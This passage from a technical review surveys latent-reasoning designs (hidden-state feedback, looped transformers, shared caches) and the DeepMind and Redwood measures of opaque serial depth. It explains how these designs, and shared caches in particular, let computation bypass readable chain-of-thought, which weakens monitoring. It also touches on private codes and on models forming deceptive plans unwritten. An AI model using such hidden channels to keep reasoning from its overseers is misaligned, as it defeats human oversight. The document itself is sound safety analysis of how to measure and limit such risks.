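Wang and colleagues replace the long sequential computation with a few parallel passes over the same text. The first is an ordinary forward pass. For the second, they shift the hidden states from the first pass one position to the right, combine them with the token embeddings using the formula above, and run the whole model again on all positions at once. A third pass does the same with the hidden states from the second. The model predicts the next token on each pass, and the total loss is the first pass's loss plus the average loss of the later passes.

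Each pass after the first carries feedback one token further, so three passes train the model on feedback across only two token steps. During generation, feedback runs for hundreds or thousands of steps, and small errors could build up. Each hidden state during generation also comes from an input that already contained feedback. Two passes train the model only on hidden states from a pass without feedback, so it takes a third pass to train it on the kind of states it receives during generation.

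Wang and colleagues made repeated feedback more stable by including a small share of three-pass batches in training. Their one-billion-parameter models used a single pass for the first 75% of training. In a run on 200 billion tokens, they used two passes for the remaining 25%, and the model became unstable when they applied the feedback more times than in training. They then used three passes for 3% of all batches and two passes for 22%. With this change, the loss stayed flat through 30 rounds of feedback, and a longer test was still stable at 1,000 rounds.

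In a longer run on 400 billion tokens, the schedule with 3% three-pass batches became unstable again, and Wang and colleagues had to use three passes throughout the last quarter of the run or add a fourth pass at the end. They don't know exactly why the hidden states settle after about three passes, and they call their schedule a heuristic. Anyone training a much larger model would have to find a new schedule by trial and error.

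#### What the model gains

The table shows results after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. All the models have one billion parameters. The two middle columns use the same weights, from the 400-billion-token run with three passes in the last quarter.

| Test | Standard, 400B tokens | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Full-bandwidth, feedback on | Standard, 1T tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
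| GSM8K | 68.4% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 46.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% |

Turning the feedback on raised scores on all four tests, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. These modest gains did not appear on every test in every run. With the lower-compute schedule, feedback slightly lowered the MATH-500 score, from 46.0% to 45.4%. Before instruction tuning, feedback gave no consistent benefit on that test.

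Wang and colleagues report that the model matches or approaches standard transformers trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. But a model that spends a quarter of its training on three passes does 1.5 times as many forward passes, so it uses about as much computation as the standard model it matches. On that reading, the method reduces the training text needed but not the training compute. It does better on some tests, as the comparison with the trillion-token model in the table shows.

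#### Shorter reasoning traces

If the model can carry intermediate results in its hidden state, it should need fewer words. Wang and colleagues found that feeding hidden states back often shortened their base model's solutions when the prompt contained no worked examples. The effect weakened when they added examples or tuned the model on instructions. They suspect this is because models without feedback wrote those examples, so imitating them leads the model to write out every step again.

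The effect is still small. In the base models Wang and colleagues tested, feedback reduced the median MATH-500 solution from 486 tokens to 467 and the median GSM8K solution from 231 to 224, but raised the HumanEval median from 96 to 108. This is some evidence that computation moves from the text into the hidden states, but far too little to tell how the reasoning multiplier would change in a large model. They suggest that further training on the model's own outputs might preserve the shorter style, but leave this to future work. Such training could have a much larger effect than they measured, because reinforcement learning with a length penalty would directly reward shorter outputs.

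### The same depth, with less of it in words

Wang and colleagues state that latent feedback provides "no added asymptotic depth" during generation. Their 24-layer model runs through its layers 100 times to write 100 tokens, so the longest possible chain of layer steps is 2,400, the same as in an ordinary 24-layer transformer. In general, when a model with *L* layers writes *T* tokens, the length of the longest possible chain is proportional to *T* × *L*, with or without feedback.

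In an ordinary transformer, a 2,400-step calculation would have to pass its intermediate results through 99 tokens that a monitor can read. With feedback, those results can pass from token to token in the hidden state instead. The total number of steps is the same, but the part of the chain that no text interrupts, known as the opaque serial depth, can grow from 24 steps to 2,400.

Unlike Coconut in latent mode, the model still writes a token at each step, but the token no longer has to contain the information used in the next step. The text could be an accurate or partial account of the reasoning, and the architecture doesn't make either more likely.

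It is unclear how much of this capacity a model uses. Wang and colleagues gave a model an initial value followed by a series of irrelevant operations, then tried to recover the value from its hidden states at the end of the sequence. Without feedback, they could not recover it from the input to the first layer at the last position. After one step of feedback, a simple classifier could recover it every time. They caution that this proves only that the information is there, not that the model uses it. Their training also applies feedback over just two or three token steps, so it gives the model little direct incentive to develop long hidden chains of reasoning. I expect longer chains only if later training rewards them. Wang and colleagues warn that their design makes CoT monitoring harder and suggest building monitors that read the hidden states.

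### Attention Latent Feedback

In November 2026, Xiong, Chen and colleagues introduced Attention Latent Feedback, which gives the model more than its last hidden state. They suspected that the last layer is a poor source because its output is used to predict the next token, which the next position receives anyway. When they fed back the output of one layer at a time, the best source was a late layer but not the final one, such as the seventh of eight.

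Each attention or feed-forward step in their model can read the outputs of the same step and all later steps at the previous position, using learned weights. The model also adds a transformed copy of the last hidden state to the token embedding, an idea they take from Recycler, a similar design by ByteDance. Most of the learned weight went to nearby outputs, and a version that simply averaged the nearest four kept 89–94% of the benefit.

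Xiong and colleagues compared their design with the Full-bandwidth Transformer under the same conditions. Both used a second pass in the last quarter of training.

| Design | Loss on new text (1.6B model) | Equivalent training data (1.6B model) | Average on 17 tests (4.0B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.058 | 1× | 45.1% |
| Full-bandwidth Transformer | 2.045 | 1.18× | 46.3% |
| Attention Latent Feedback | 2.033 | 1.38× | 47.0% |

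In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the Full-bandwidth Transformer was equivalent to using only 1.18 times as many tokens, compared with roughly 1.5 times in Wang and colleagues' summary. Xiong and colleagues used a different kind of model and fewer passes, so the lower figure doesn't refute the higher one, but it does suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the setup. Their tests also required only short or multiple-choice answers, so they don't show whether feedback shortens written reasoning.

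The new design lets more information pass through a channel that overseers cannot read, and that information can enter at every layer. The longest unreadable chain of computation does not get longer, because the last hidden state could already reach the first layer.

#### What remains of the training cost

The second pass raises the training compute of Attention Latent Feedback by about 25%. The resulting model matches a standard model of the same size trained on 38% more data, so the standard model needs about 10% more compute to perform as well. But if a developer can also enlarge the model, Xiong and colleagues find that spending the extra 25% on a bigger standard model works about as well, which is close to what nostalgebraist had suggested. The case for latent feedback is therefore strongest when training text is scarce or when a bigger model would cost too much to run, since feedback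 adds only about 1% to the computation per generated token.

Feeding hidden states back also slows reinforcement learning, which developers use to produce reasoning models. The training often has to calculate how likely the current model is to produce each token of a CoT that an earlier version wrote. An ordinary transformer can do this for the whole text in one parallel pass. With feedback, each token's probability depends on hidden states that the current model must first rebuild token by token, so a CoT of 10,000 tokens requires 10,000 sequential steps.

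Wang and colleagues propose either approximating these states with a few parallel passes, as in pretraining, or reusing the ones the earlier version of the model produced. When they reconstructed a model's internal record of four maths solutions, averaging 420 tokens each, three passes were enough to recover the model's most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. This is encouraging for the first approach, but the solutions were short, and the researchers haven't tried either approach in reinforcement learning.

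## Recurrent depth: running the same layers several times

Continuous thought carries hidden states from one token to the next. Recurrent depth sends them back to an earlier layer within the same token, so the same layers process them again. Each run through those layers is called a loop, and such a model is also called a looped transformer. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, but for years researchers tried it only in fairly small models.

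In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) scaled recurrent depth to a 3.5-billion-parameter model called Huginn.

### How Huginn works

Huginn has three groups of layers. Two opening layers convert the input tokens *x* into vectors *e*. A core block of four layers then runs *r* times, and whoever runs the model chooses *r*. Two closing layers convert the result into probabilities *p* for the next token:

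*e* = *P*(*x*)

*s*₀ = random noise

*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁) for *i* = 1, …, *r*

*p* = *C*(*s*ᵣ)

*P* is the opening layers, *R* is the core block, *C* is the closing layers, and *s*ᵢ is the hidden state after *i* loops. Each loop concatenates the previous state with *e*, uses a learned matrix to reduce the combined vector to the normal length, and passes the result through the four core layers.

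The core block receives *e* again on every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps and needs the data at each one. If the input entered only at the start, the process would not be stable. The random starting state encourages the model to reach the same final state wherever it begins, and in their tests it followed similar paths from different starting points.

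Huginn stores only eight layers, but with 32 loops a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 of them.

During training, the software picks the number of loops at random, with an average of 32. Most picks are below the average and a few are far above it, so the model learns to produce usable output after few loops or many. To save memory, the software sends the training signal back through only the last eight loops. Arike expects this to limit what the model learns in pretraining, because the signal can't directly reward a plan that starts in the first loop and helps in the thirtieth. He adds that a developer could extend the signal to earlier loops in later training.

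Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn on about 800 billion tokens, weighted heavily towards code and mathematics. Their first two attempts failed. In one, the hidden states for all tokens in a sequence became almost identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so it predicted text equally well with one loop and with 32. Ordinary next-token training evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use its loops. They solved the problem by rearranging the normalisation steps, which keep the hidden states at a steady scale, and lowering the learning rate.

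### Where the scores level off

The table shows Huginn's scores on four multiple-choice tests, as reported in the later conference version of the paper by Geiping and colleagues. Random guessing would score 25% on each.

| Loops | SciQ (science facts) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | ARC-Challenge (harder science) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 29.3% | 24.1% | 23.6% |
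| 4 | 80.0% | 43.5% | 28.0% | 23.4% |
| 8 | 92.1% | 58.5% | 35.2% | 25.3% |
| 16 | 93.9% | 64.7% | 37.7% | 31.3% |
| 32 | 93.5% | 65.2% | 38.2% | 31.4% |

The score on SciQ is close to its peak after eight loops. The score on MMLU is still at the level of guessing after eight loops, and rises only between eight and 16. Going from 16 loops to 32 adds less than one point on any of the four tests. On GSM8K word problems, which Huginn answered with a written CoT, its score rose from 0% with one loop to about 42% with 32. Geiping and colleagues found that scores followed an S-shaped curve on every task and levelled off later on harder tasks.

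Accuracy also keeps improving for more loops when the prompt contains more worked examples. On ARC-Challenge, it levelled off after 8–12 loops with no examples, about 20 with one, and 32 with 25–50 examples.

Curves like these exaggerate the benefit of looping, because a model that has learned to use many loops does badly when it has to stop after one. Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin of Huginn on the same kind of data that ran the core block only once. After 180 billion tokens, the twin scored 73.2% on SciQ, while Huginn scored 54.1% with one loop and 80.6% with 32. Huginn with 32 loops therefore beat the twin by 7.4 points, much less than the 26.5 points it gained over its own one-loop score. On GSM8K its advantage over the twin was proportionally much larger, at 10.2% against 2.2%.

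The twin had as many parameters as Huginn but used far less computation. Training Huginn took about as much computation as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens. The conference version includes a model of that size, an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 also trained on about 800 billion tokens. It scored 59.5% on MMLU, compared with 31.4% for Huginn. On GSM8K it scored 32.4%, compared with 34.6% for Huginn, or 42.8% when Huginn received the questions in a chat format. These results fit the idea that loops help with reasoning more than with knowledge, but the large amount of code and maths in Huginn's training data could also explain them. Geiping and colleagues leave a precise comparison at equal compute to future work.

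### Larger training runs, fewer loops

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, a family of looped models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Ouro has no separate opening and closing layers, so each loop runs the whole stack. Training began with eight loops, but the loss spiked, so Zhu and colleagues cut the number to four.

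Ouro's accuracy peaks at about the number of loops it trained with, so an operator can't keep improving it just by adding loops. The smaller base model scored 41.2% on MMLU with one loop, 60.4% with two, 66.7% with three and 67.5% with four, then fell to 64.5% with eight. The decline can be much steeper in the versions tuned to write a chain of thought. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the larger tuned model fell from 76.4% with four loops to 39.3% with eight.

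Zhu and colleagues report that their looped models match ordinary ones with two to three times as many parameters. With four loops, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro matched the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 on a set of hard reasoning tasks (71.0% each). It scored higher on MATH-500 (82.4% to 59.6%) but lower on MMLU (67.4% to 73.2%). Ouro needs less memory for its weights but more computation, because four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take more computation than one pass through four billion. The two models were also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping.

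*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin that runs its whole stack of layers twice. The model has three billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and was trained on 28 trillion tokens. The developers found that more than two passes improved it only slightly and made training much slower and less stable. Adding a loop to an ordinary model after pretraining worked significantly worse than looping from the start.

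The new base model scored 63.8% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 47.6% for the previous Nanbeige model of the same size. The developers also improved the training data, so the gain can't be attributed to looping alone.

Huginn averaged 32 loops in training, while Ouro used four and Nanbeige two, so the models trained on the most text used the fewest loops. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but smaller experiments also suggest that the first few loops matter most. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) finds diminishing returns from extra loops, although the benefit of looping persists as models get larger. Looping the whole stack or just its middle third worked over a wider range of loop counts than looping the attention and feed-forward steps separately.

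### Better reasoning with the same stored knowledge

Zhu and colleagues tested whether looping lets a model store more facts or use them better. They trained small models on made-up biographies and estimated how much information each model had memorised. The models stored about two bits per parameter with either one loop or four.

To test reasoning, they had the model evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23 and answer immediately. The table shows results for the longest expressions, which have 24 operations.

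| Model | Layers stored | Layers run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 3 | 11.0% |
| Looped four times | 3 | 12 | 92.2% |
| Looped twice | 6 | 12 | 35.1% |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 34.8% |

Three layers looped four times did far better than 12 separate layers, although both take the same amount of computation. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that a looped model can learn a procedure once and reuse it, while an ordinary model has to learn it again in different layers. This case was unusually favourable to looping. With 16 operations, the same two models scored 95.8% and 94.4%.

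Looped models also needed fewer training examples to answer three-hop questions about made-up facts. The earlier two-hop experiments suggest that this is because looping sends late hidden states back through the early layers on every pass, much as Biran and colleagues did by hand to correct failed answers.

Looping may also allow faster search than continuous thought. Zhu and colleagues prove that a simplified looped transformer can determine whether one point in a network is reachable from another, using a number of loops that grows with the logarithm of the distance between them. On each loop, it joins the paths it has already found, so its reach doubles from one link to two, then four, then eight. In their comparison, continuous thought advances one link at a time. The proof assumes a simplified form of attention that Ouro doesn't use, so it shows what looping could do in principle but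 doesn't explain Ouro's scores.

Other studies find the same split between knowledge and reasoning. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), looped models were worse at predicting text and memorising than ordinary models that used the same amount of computation, but they showed a bias towards reasoning. Sebastian Raschka's September 2026 article on looped transformers describes a study in which reusing layers improved performance on multi-step maths but barely changed memorisation.

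Raschka also describes SMELT, a September 2026 design that addresses the extra computation recurrence requires. It runs the middle half of its layers twice and narrows the hidden states to compensate. It then restores the lost parameters by adding "experts", feed-forward components that the model uses selectively. The researchers estimate that SMELT needs 6.8–18% less training compute to reach the same loss as an ordinary model with roughly equal computation per token, parameter count and cache memory. This is better evidence than a comparison with a smaller ordinary model. The reduction is modest, but large enough to interest a developer planning an expensive training run.

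### Letting the number of loops vary

Some tokens are easy to predict, so running every loop for them wastes computation. Huginn can stop early without special training. After each loop, it compares the next-token probabilities with those from the previous loop and stops when they barely differ. Stopping early barely changed Huginn's score on a conversation test (5.56, compared with 5.63 without it). On average, the model ran 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school maths, so the loop count is a poor guide to how much step-by-step reasoning a question requires.

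Ouro has a learned gate that gives a probability λ of stopping after each loop. The model stops when the cumulative probability,

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₜ),

reaches a threshold that the operator chooses. If λ is 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the cumulative probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 would stop the model there. Zhu and colleagues train the gate to continue only when another loop would noticeably reduce the loss. With an average of 2.5 loops, the model scored about 66% on MMLU, not far below its score with all four.

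These savings are harder to get in practice, because Ouro's released code, as Raschka points out, computes every loop before selecting which output to use. Variable loop counts also caused trouble when Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, because the fast software for generating text is built for every token to take the same path. But the gate wasn't the only obstacle, since training with a fixed four loops didn't improve the model either.

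### A token after every set of loops

In Coconut's latent mode, the model can take many steps without writing anything. A looped model writes a readable token after each set of loops, and it doesn't carry its final state over to the next token unless a developer adds a connection for that. The next token can attend to states from earlier tokens, but only those from lower in the unrolled stack (the sequence of layers with every loop counted separately). Arike describes this as information moving "vertically and diagonally but not horizontally".

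A small, fixed number of loops therefore makes a model resemble a somewhat deeper ordinary transformer. Nanbeige runs its 22 layers twice, for a total of 44, which is still fewer than DeepSeek V3's roughly 60. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) cautions that repeating shared layers is not equivalent to having the same number of separate ones. But for oversight, the number of steps the model can take before it has to write something matters more than whether those steps share weights.

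The resemblance weakens as the loop count rises. The larger Ouro model runs 192 layers per token, and an operator can set Huginn's loop count as high as they like. The length of the text doesn't show how many layers the model ran. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that loops take up no space in the context, unlike written reasoning, pause tokens and continuous thoughts.

Extra loops don't necessarily mean less written reasoning. In a comment on Arike's post, nostalgebraist argues that a developer could use both to solve harder problems, much as GPT-4's greater ability to reason within one forward pass didn't lead people to use less written reasoning. The Ouro models tuned for reasoning do use both. Arike replies that among models with similar overall abilities, the one with the weakest forward passes would still be the safest, because it is less able to form a deceptive plan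 without writing it down.

Huginn can also carry its hidden state from one token to the next, as continuous thought does, by starting each token from the previous token's final state instead of from random noise. Geiping and colleagues never trained it to do this, but it worked, and the model needed one or two fewer loops on average. Arike calls this by far the most concerning part of the paper because it allows hidden reasoning of any length, although the model didn't seem to perform better with it.

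### When loops share a cache

A model can also carry latent reasoning from token to token through its cache, which stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. In a looped model, these keys and values differ from loop to loop, so four loops normally need four times the cache memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) warns that this can make a looped model impractical on devices with limited memory. According to *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026), the second pass through the layers also doubles the memory that attention needs while processing the prompt.

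Developers can save memory by letting several loops share one set of stored values. Zhu and colleagues tried this while Ouro was generating text.

| What Ouro keeps | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from all four loops | 78.9% | 82.4% | 4× |
| Last loop only | 78.9% | 80.4% | 1× |
| Average of the four | 78.7% | 78.5% | 1× |
| First loop only | 18.7% | 8.4% | 1× |

Keeping only the last loop's values reduces memory use by three-quarters with almost no loss of accuracy, but it also changes how far latent reasoning can extend.

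If each loop has its own cache, loop 1 at a new token reads what loop 1 stored at earlier tokens, loop 2 reads what loop 2 stored, and so on. Information can only move forward through the layers and loops, so a cap on loops per token also limits how many sequential steps a calculation can take across the whole answer without passing through text. If loop 1 can read what a later loop stored at earlier tokens, that information can go through the loops again.

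In Huginn's version of sharing, the operator sets the number of cache slots, and the loops take turns using them. If the model runs eight loops with four slots, loop 5 overwrites what loop 1 stored, so the next token's first loop reads a result from the previous token's fifth. The model works on that result for four more loops and stores it in the same slot, where the next token reads it. Each token therefore adds four loops to the chain of computation. After 100 tokens the chain could be about 400 loops long, although no single token had more than eight. The written tokens might be meaningless filler or harmless reasoning about something else. Geiping and colleagues note that sharing makes the computation deeper than the number of loops.

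The same argument applies to Ouro when it keeps only the last loop's values. Loop 1 then reads the values loop 4 computed for earlier tokens, so each token can extend the chain by three loops, or 72 layers in the smaller model. Averaging the four sets of values also allows this. Keeping only the first loop's values would prevent it, but that option severely lowered Ouro's scores.

The argument doesn't apply to every looped model. Nanbeige's developers tried a shared cache, found that it consistently reduced the benefit of looping, and released the model with separate caches. Huginn is also unaffected if it has at least as many slots as loops. The argument also doesn't apply to a shared cache if later loops only read what earlier loops stored, because information still can't move back down.

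Even where the route exists, a model may not have learned to use it. In ordinary training, a looped model processes all positions together, one loop at a time, so no results from later loops exist when the first loop runs. Huginn and Ouro started sharing only when they generated text, and their scores stayed about the same or fell slightly, so there is no sign that they gained a longer chain of reasoning. Training a model to use the route would be slow for the same reason that training continuous thoughts is slow. Reinforcement learning might still encourage a model to use the route, because the model learns from text that it generates one token at a time.

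The closest thing to a public reply is a statement about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses recurrent depth. Raschka quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the depth of its computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This rules out a long hidden chain of reasoning if Pachocki was counting paths that run through the cache from one token to another, but not if he meant the depth for a single token. The quote doesn't make clear which he meant. To treat a cap on loops as a limit on unread reasoning, outsiders would need to know both how many loops a model runs and how it shares its cache.

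## Opaque serial depth: how much reasoning can go unwritten

Nanbeige runs 44 layers for each token and the larger Ouro model runs 192, while Coconut ran GPT-2 six extra times before it answered. These counts are hard to compare, partly because there is no agreed definition of a layer. An attention step involves more consecutive operations than a plain matrix multiplication, and a normalisation step might or might not count as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a finer unit. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as written text.

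### Counting steps in a circuit

The unit comes from complexity theory. A circuit breaks a calculation into small operations, called gates, and wires carry numbers from one gate to the next. In the DeepMind version, a gate can transform one number or combine two, for example by adding or multiplying them. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so a circuit can have billions of gates and still be shallow.

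For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions. But a circuit can add four pairs at the same time, then add the four results as two pairs, and then add the last two numbers, which gives a depth of three. Adding *n* numbers takes a depth of ⌈log₂ *n*⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Most of a language model's computation consists of very long sums, so logarithms appear in all the formulas below.

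Many circuits can compute the same function, and some are needlessly deep. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use the shallowest one:

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of length(*P*))

Here *f* is the function the network computes. The number of gates in *C* may grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters. Without this limit, a table listing the output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit.

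Opaque serial depth treats the whole process of writing an answer as one large circuit, in which each forward pass feeds the later ones. Certain points in the circuit are marked as interpretable, including the prompt and the final output. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two marked points with no marked point in between. In an ordinary transformer, every written token is a marked point, so this path is a single forward pass, however long the CoT.

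Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large network in practice, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights (depth 1), adds the results (depth 2) and applies the activation function (depth 1), for a depth of 4. The output does the same without the activation function, for a depth of 3. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

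Widening both hidden layers from four units to 1,000 would raise the total only to 25, because each sum would take ten steps instead of two. Adding layers of the same width increases depth much faster, since each one adds its full depth to the path.

### The same count for real models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this calculation by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers a window of only 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. Attention in the other four covers the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens, which raises their depth to 181. The input step, a final normalisation and the output step add 19, 17 and 12:

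22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 19 + 17 + 12 = 4,490

Attending to 64 times as much text adds only 12 steps to a layer, again because sums grow so slowly in depth.

| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The last column shows bounds from a program, released by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, that calculates a bound from a model's code in a few seconds. These bounds are about 28% higher than the manual ones because the program misses some shortcuts. For instance, it may count adding a constant as a separate step when a circuit could include the constant in the preceding sum. The program needs only the architecture, so a developer can run it before training the model.

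They also used the program on a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its feed-forward components for each token. The model had 91 billion parameters, with 11 billion active at a time, and a depth of 4,096. They conclude that such models probably have lower depth than ordinary ones like Gemma 3 12B. But their model also had only 28 layers to Gemma's 48, which explains much of the difference. Later figures from the same program don't fit their conclusion. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B and 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, a larger ordinary model.

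### How depth grows in other designs

Depth can be calculated exactly only for a specific model, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out how it grows for families of designs. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, *D* the length of a hidden state and *N* the number of continuous thoughts. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
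|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
| Continuous thought | *N* × *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Text diffusion, with readable intermediate text | One pass through the network |
| Opaque memory that persists between queries | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

The recurrent networks here pass a state from each token to the next within the same layer. A path can therefore go up to the next layer or across to the next token, but never back down. With 60 layers and 10,000 tokens, it can make at most 10,060 moves. Continuous thought feeds the last hidden state back into the first layer, so with 10,000 thoughts a path could pass through 600,000 layers.

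Some designs that run one token at a time are shallower than they look. One example from Redwood Research is Mamba, a recurrent alternative to attention. Developers usually run it token by token, but an equivalent calculation can process all the tokens in parallel, much as a circuit can add eight numbers in pairs. The definition uses the shallowest equivalent circuit, so Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

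A text diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and then revises the whole draft several times. If people can read each draft, the longest unwritten path is a single revision. A model with opaque memory, by contrast, can store hidden states, process them further during a later query and store the result, so the unwritten path can keep growing for as long as people use the model.

### Redwood's rule for readable text

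All these results depend on which points count as interpretable, which the DeepMind definition does not specify. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning using only the information at that point. The other is to consider how the model was trained, since a model that learned to imitate human writing should use words roughly as humans do, unless later training strongly pushed it away from this. They think reinforcement learning has so far shaped the CoT less than pretraining has, but warn that this could change if developers use much more of it.

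Redwood Research turned the second idea into a fixed rule in September 2026, and Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, later presented it as a paper. They call their measure NLS depth, for natural-language-separated depth. A model's output counts as a readable bottleneck under these conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, which can include code and images as well as prose.
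- The output consists only of tokens that got their meaning from that pretraining, or that have an assigned meaning, such as a marker for the end of a text.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different type of data.
- No training signal flows backwards through the tokens.

Sheffield and colleagues think the last condition follows from the others, but they state it separately because it is important. In an ordinary model, choosing a token blocks the training signal. If the signal could pass through, training would adjust each output to be more useful to the next forward pass, whether or not a person could still understand it.

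Continuous thoughts break the rule because a hidden state can take values that correspond to no token. The invented tokens of Ramji and colleagues also break it because they never had a human meaning. In the Full-bandwidth Transformer, the written tokens may satisfy the rule, but the hidden state is passed along with them, so information can also take a route that people can't read.

The condition about types of data is there to close a loophole. A developer could train a translator that turns hidden states into passages of text and back, and insert it between the forward passes of a continuous-thought model. The model would appear to reason in English, but the passages would be a code for its hidden states.

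#### Why garbled text still counts

Ordinary post-training never changes a model's NLS depth, even if it makes the CoT impossible to follow. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese would count as readable, and so would a private code that emerged during reinforcement learning.

Redwood chose this because it wanted a measure that a company could calculate before training, when the design is still easy to change. A company can only find out that its model writes gibberish after training it. A legibility requirement would also encourage companies to train the CoT directly to look like clean English, which might make it a less accurate account of the model's reasoning. Redwood also suspects that garbled text will be easier to fix in models with low depth.

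The drawback of this choice is that a model can have a low NLS depth even if a monitor can't understand its CoT. Redwood recommends a separate check, which is to have another model paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance drops. The paraphrase would probably not preserve a private code. This test, too, is only possible once the model exists.

### One model in four configurations

Redwood also allows more computation per gate than DeepMind does. Its gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so several small operations often fit into one gate. For Gemma 3 1B, Redwood gets a depth of 1,954, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490. Both are valid upper bounds under their own rules, but one model's DeepMind figure isn't comparable with another's Redwood figure.

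For a standard transformer with *L* layers, hidden states of length *d* and a text of *S* tokens, Redwood's approximate formula is

NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

The first term in the brackets comes from sums over the hidden state in the attention and feed-forward steps, and the second comes from combining information across the text. The 17 covers smaller sums and other operations. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, very close to Redwood's detailed count.

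A hypothetical model has 60 layers and a hidden size of 8,192 (2¹³), and it processes a text of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷). Each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86.

| Configuration | Calculation | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CoT of any length | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| Whole stack looped twice | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
| Whole stack looped four times | 4 × 5,160 | 20,640 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

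Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written CoT whose NLS depth exceeds 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. The hypothetical model stays below 17,000 with two or three loops and exceeds it by about 20% with four. With 1,000 continuous thoughts, its depth is about 300 times that figure. A few loops therefore keep a model in or near the range of existing transformers, while a long series of continuous thoughts takes it far outside that range.

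The loop figures are based on each loop having its own cache. If the loops shared a cache that let each new token extend the unwritten path by three loops, 1,000 tokens would give a depth of about 15 million, three times the figure for continuous thought. Redwood's method of multiplying depth by the number of loops would badly understate the depth of such a model.

Ordinary scaling increases depth slowly. Redwood found that depth in open models has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters per token. If developers increase that number with the square root of training compute, depth rises with the eighth root of compute. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so depth would grow about 22% a year (5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22) and double every three to four years. Ordinary scaling would then take about seven years to add as much depth as looping a model four times,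 and more than 30 to match 1,000 continuous thoughts.

### When depth depends on a judgement

The two groups disagree about the blended token embeddings in Soft Thinking. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count these blends as interpretable because they consist of tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. Redwood counts them as opaque because pretraining never included such averages and they don't correspond to anything in ordinary language. With 1,000 blended steps, the 60-layer model would have a depth of about 5,160 on the first view and about 5.16 million on the second.

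For existing models, the evidence favours DeepMind's reading, because Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that each blend in QwQ-32B was almost a single token. Redwood's stricter rule has the advantage of also covering models that have learned to use the less likely tokens in a blend.

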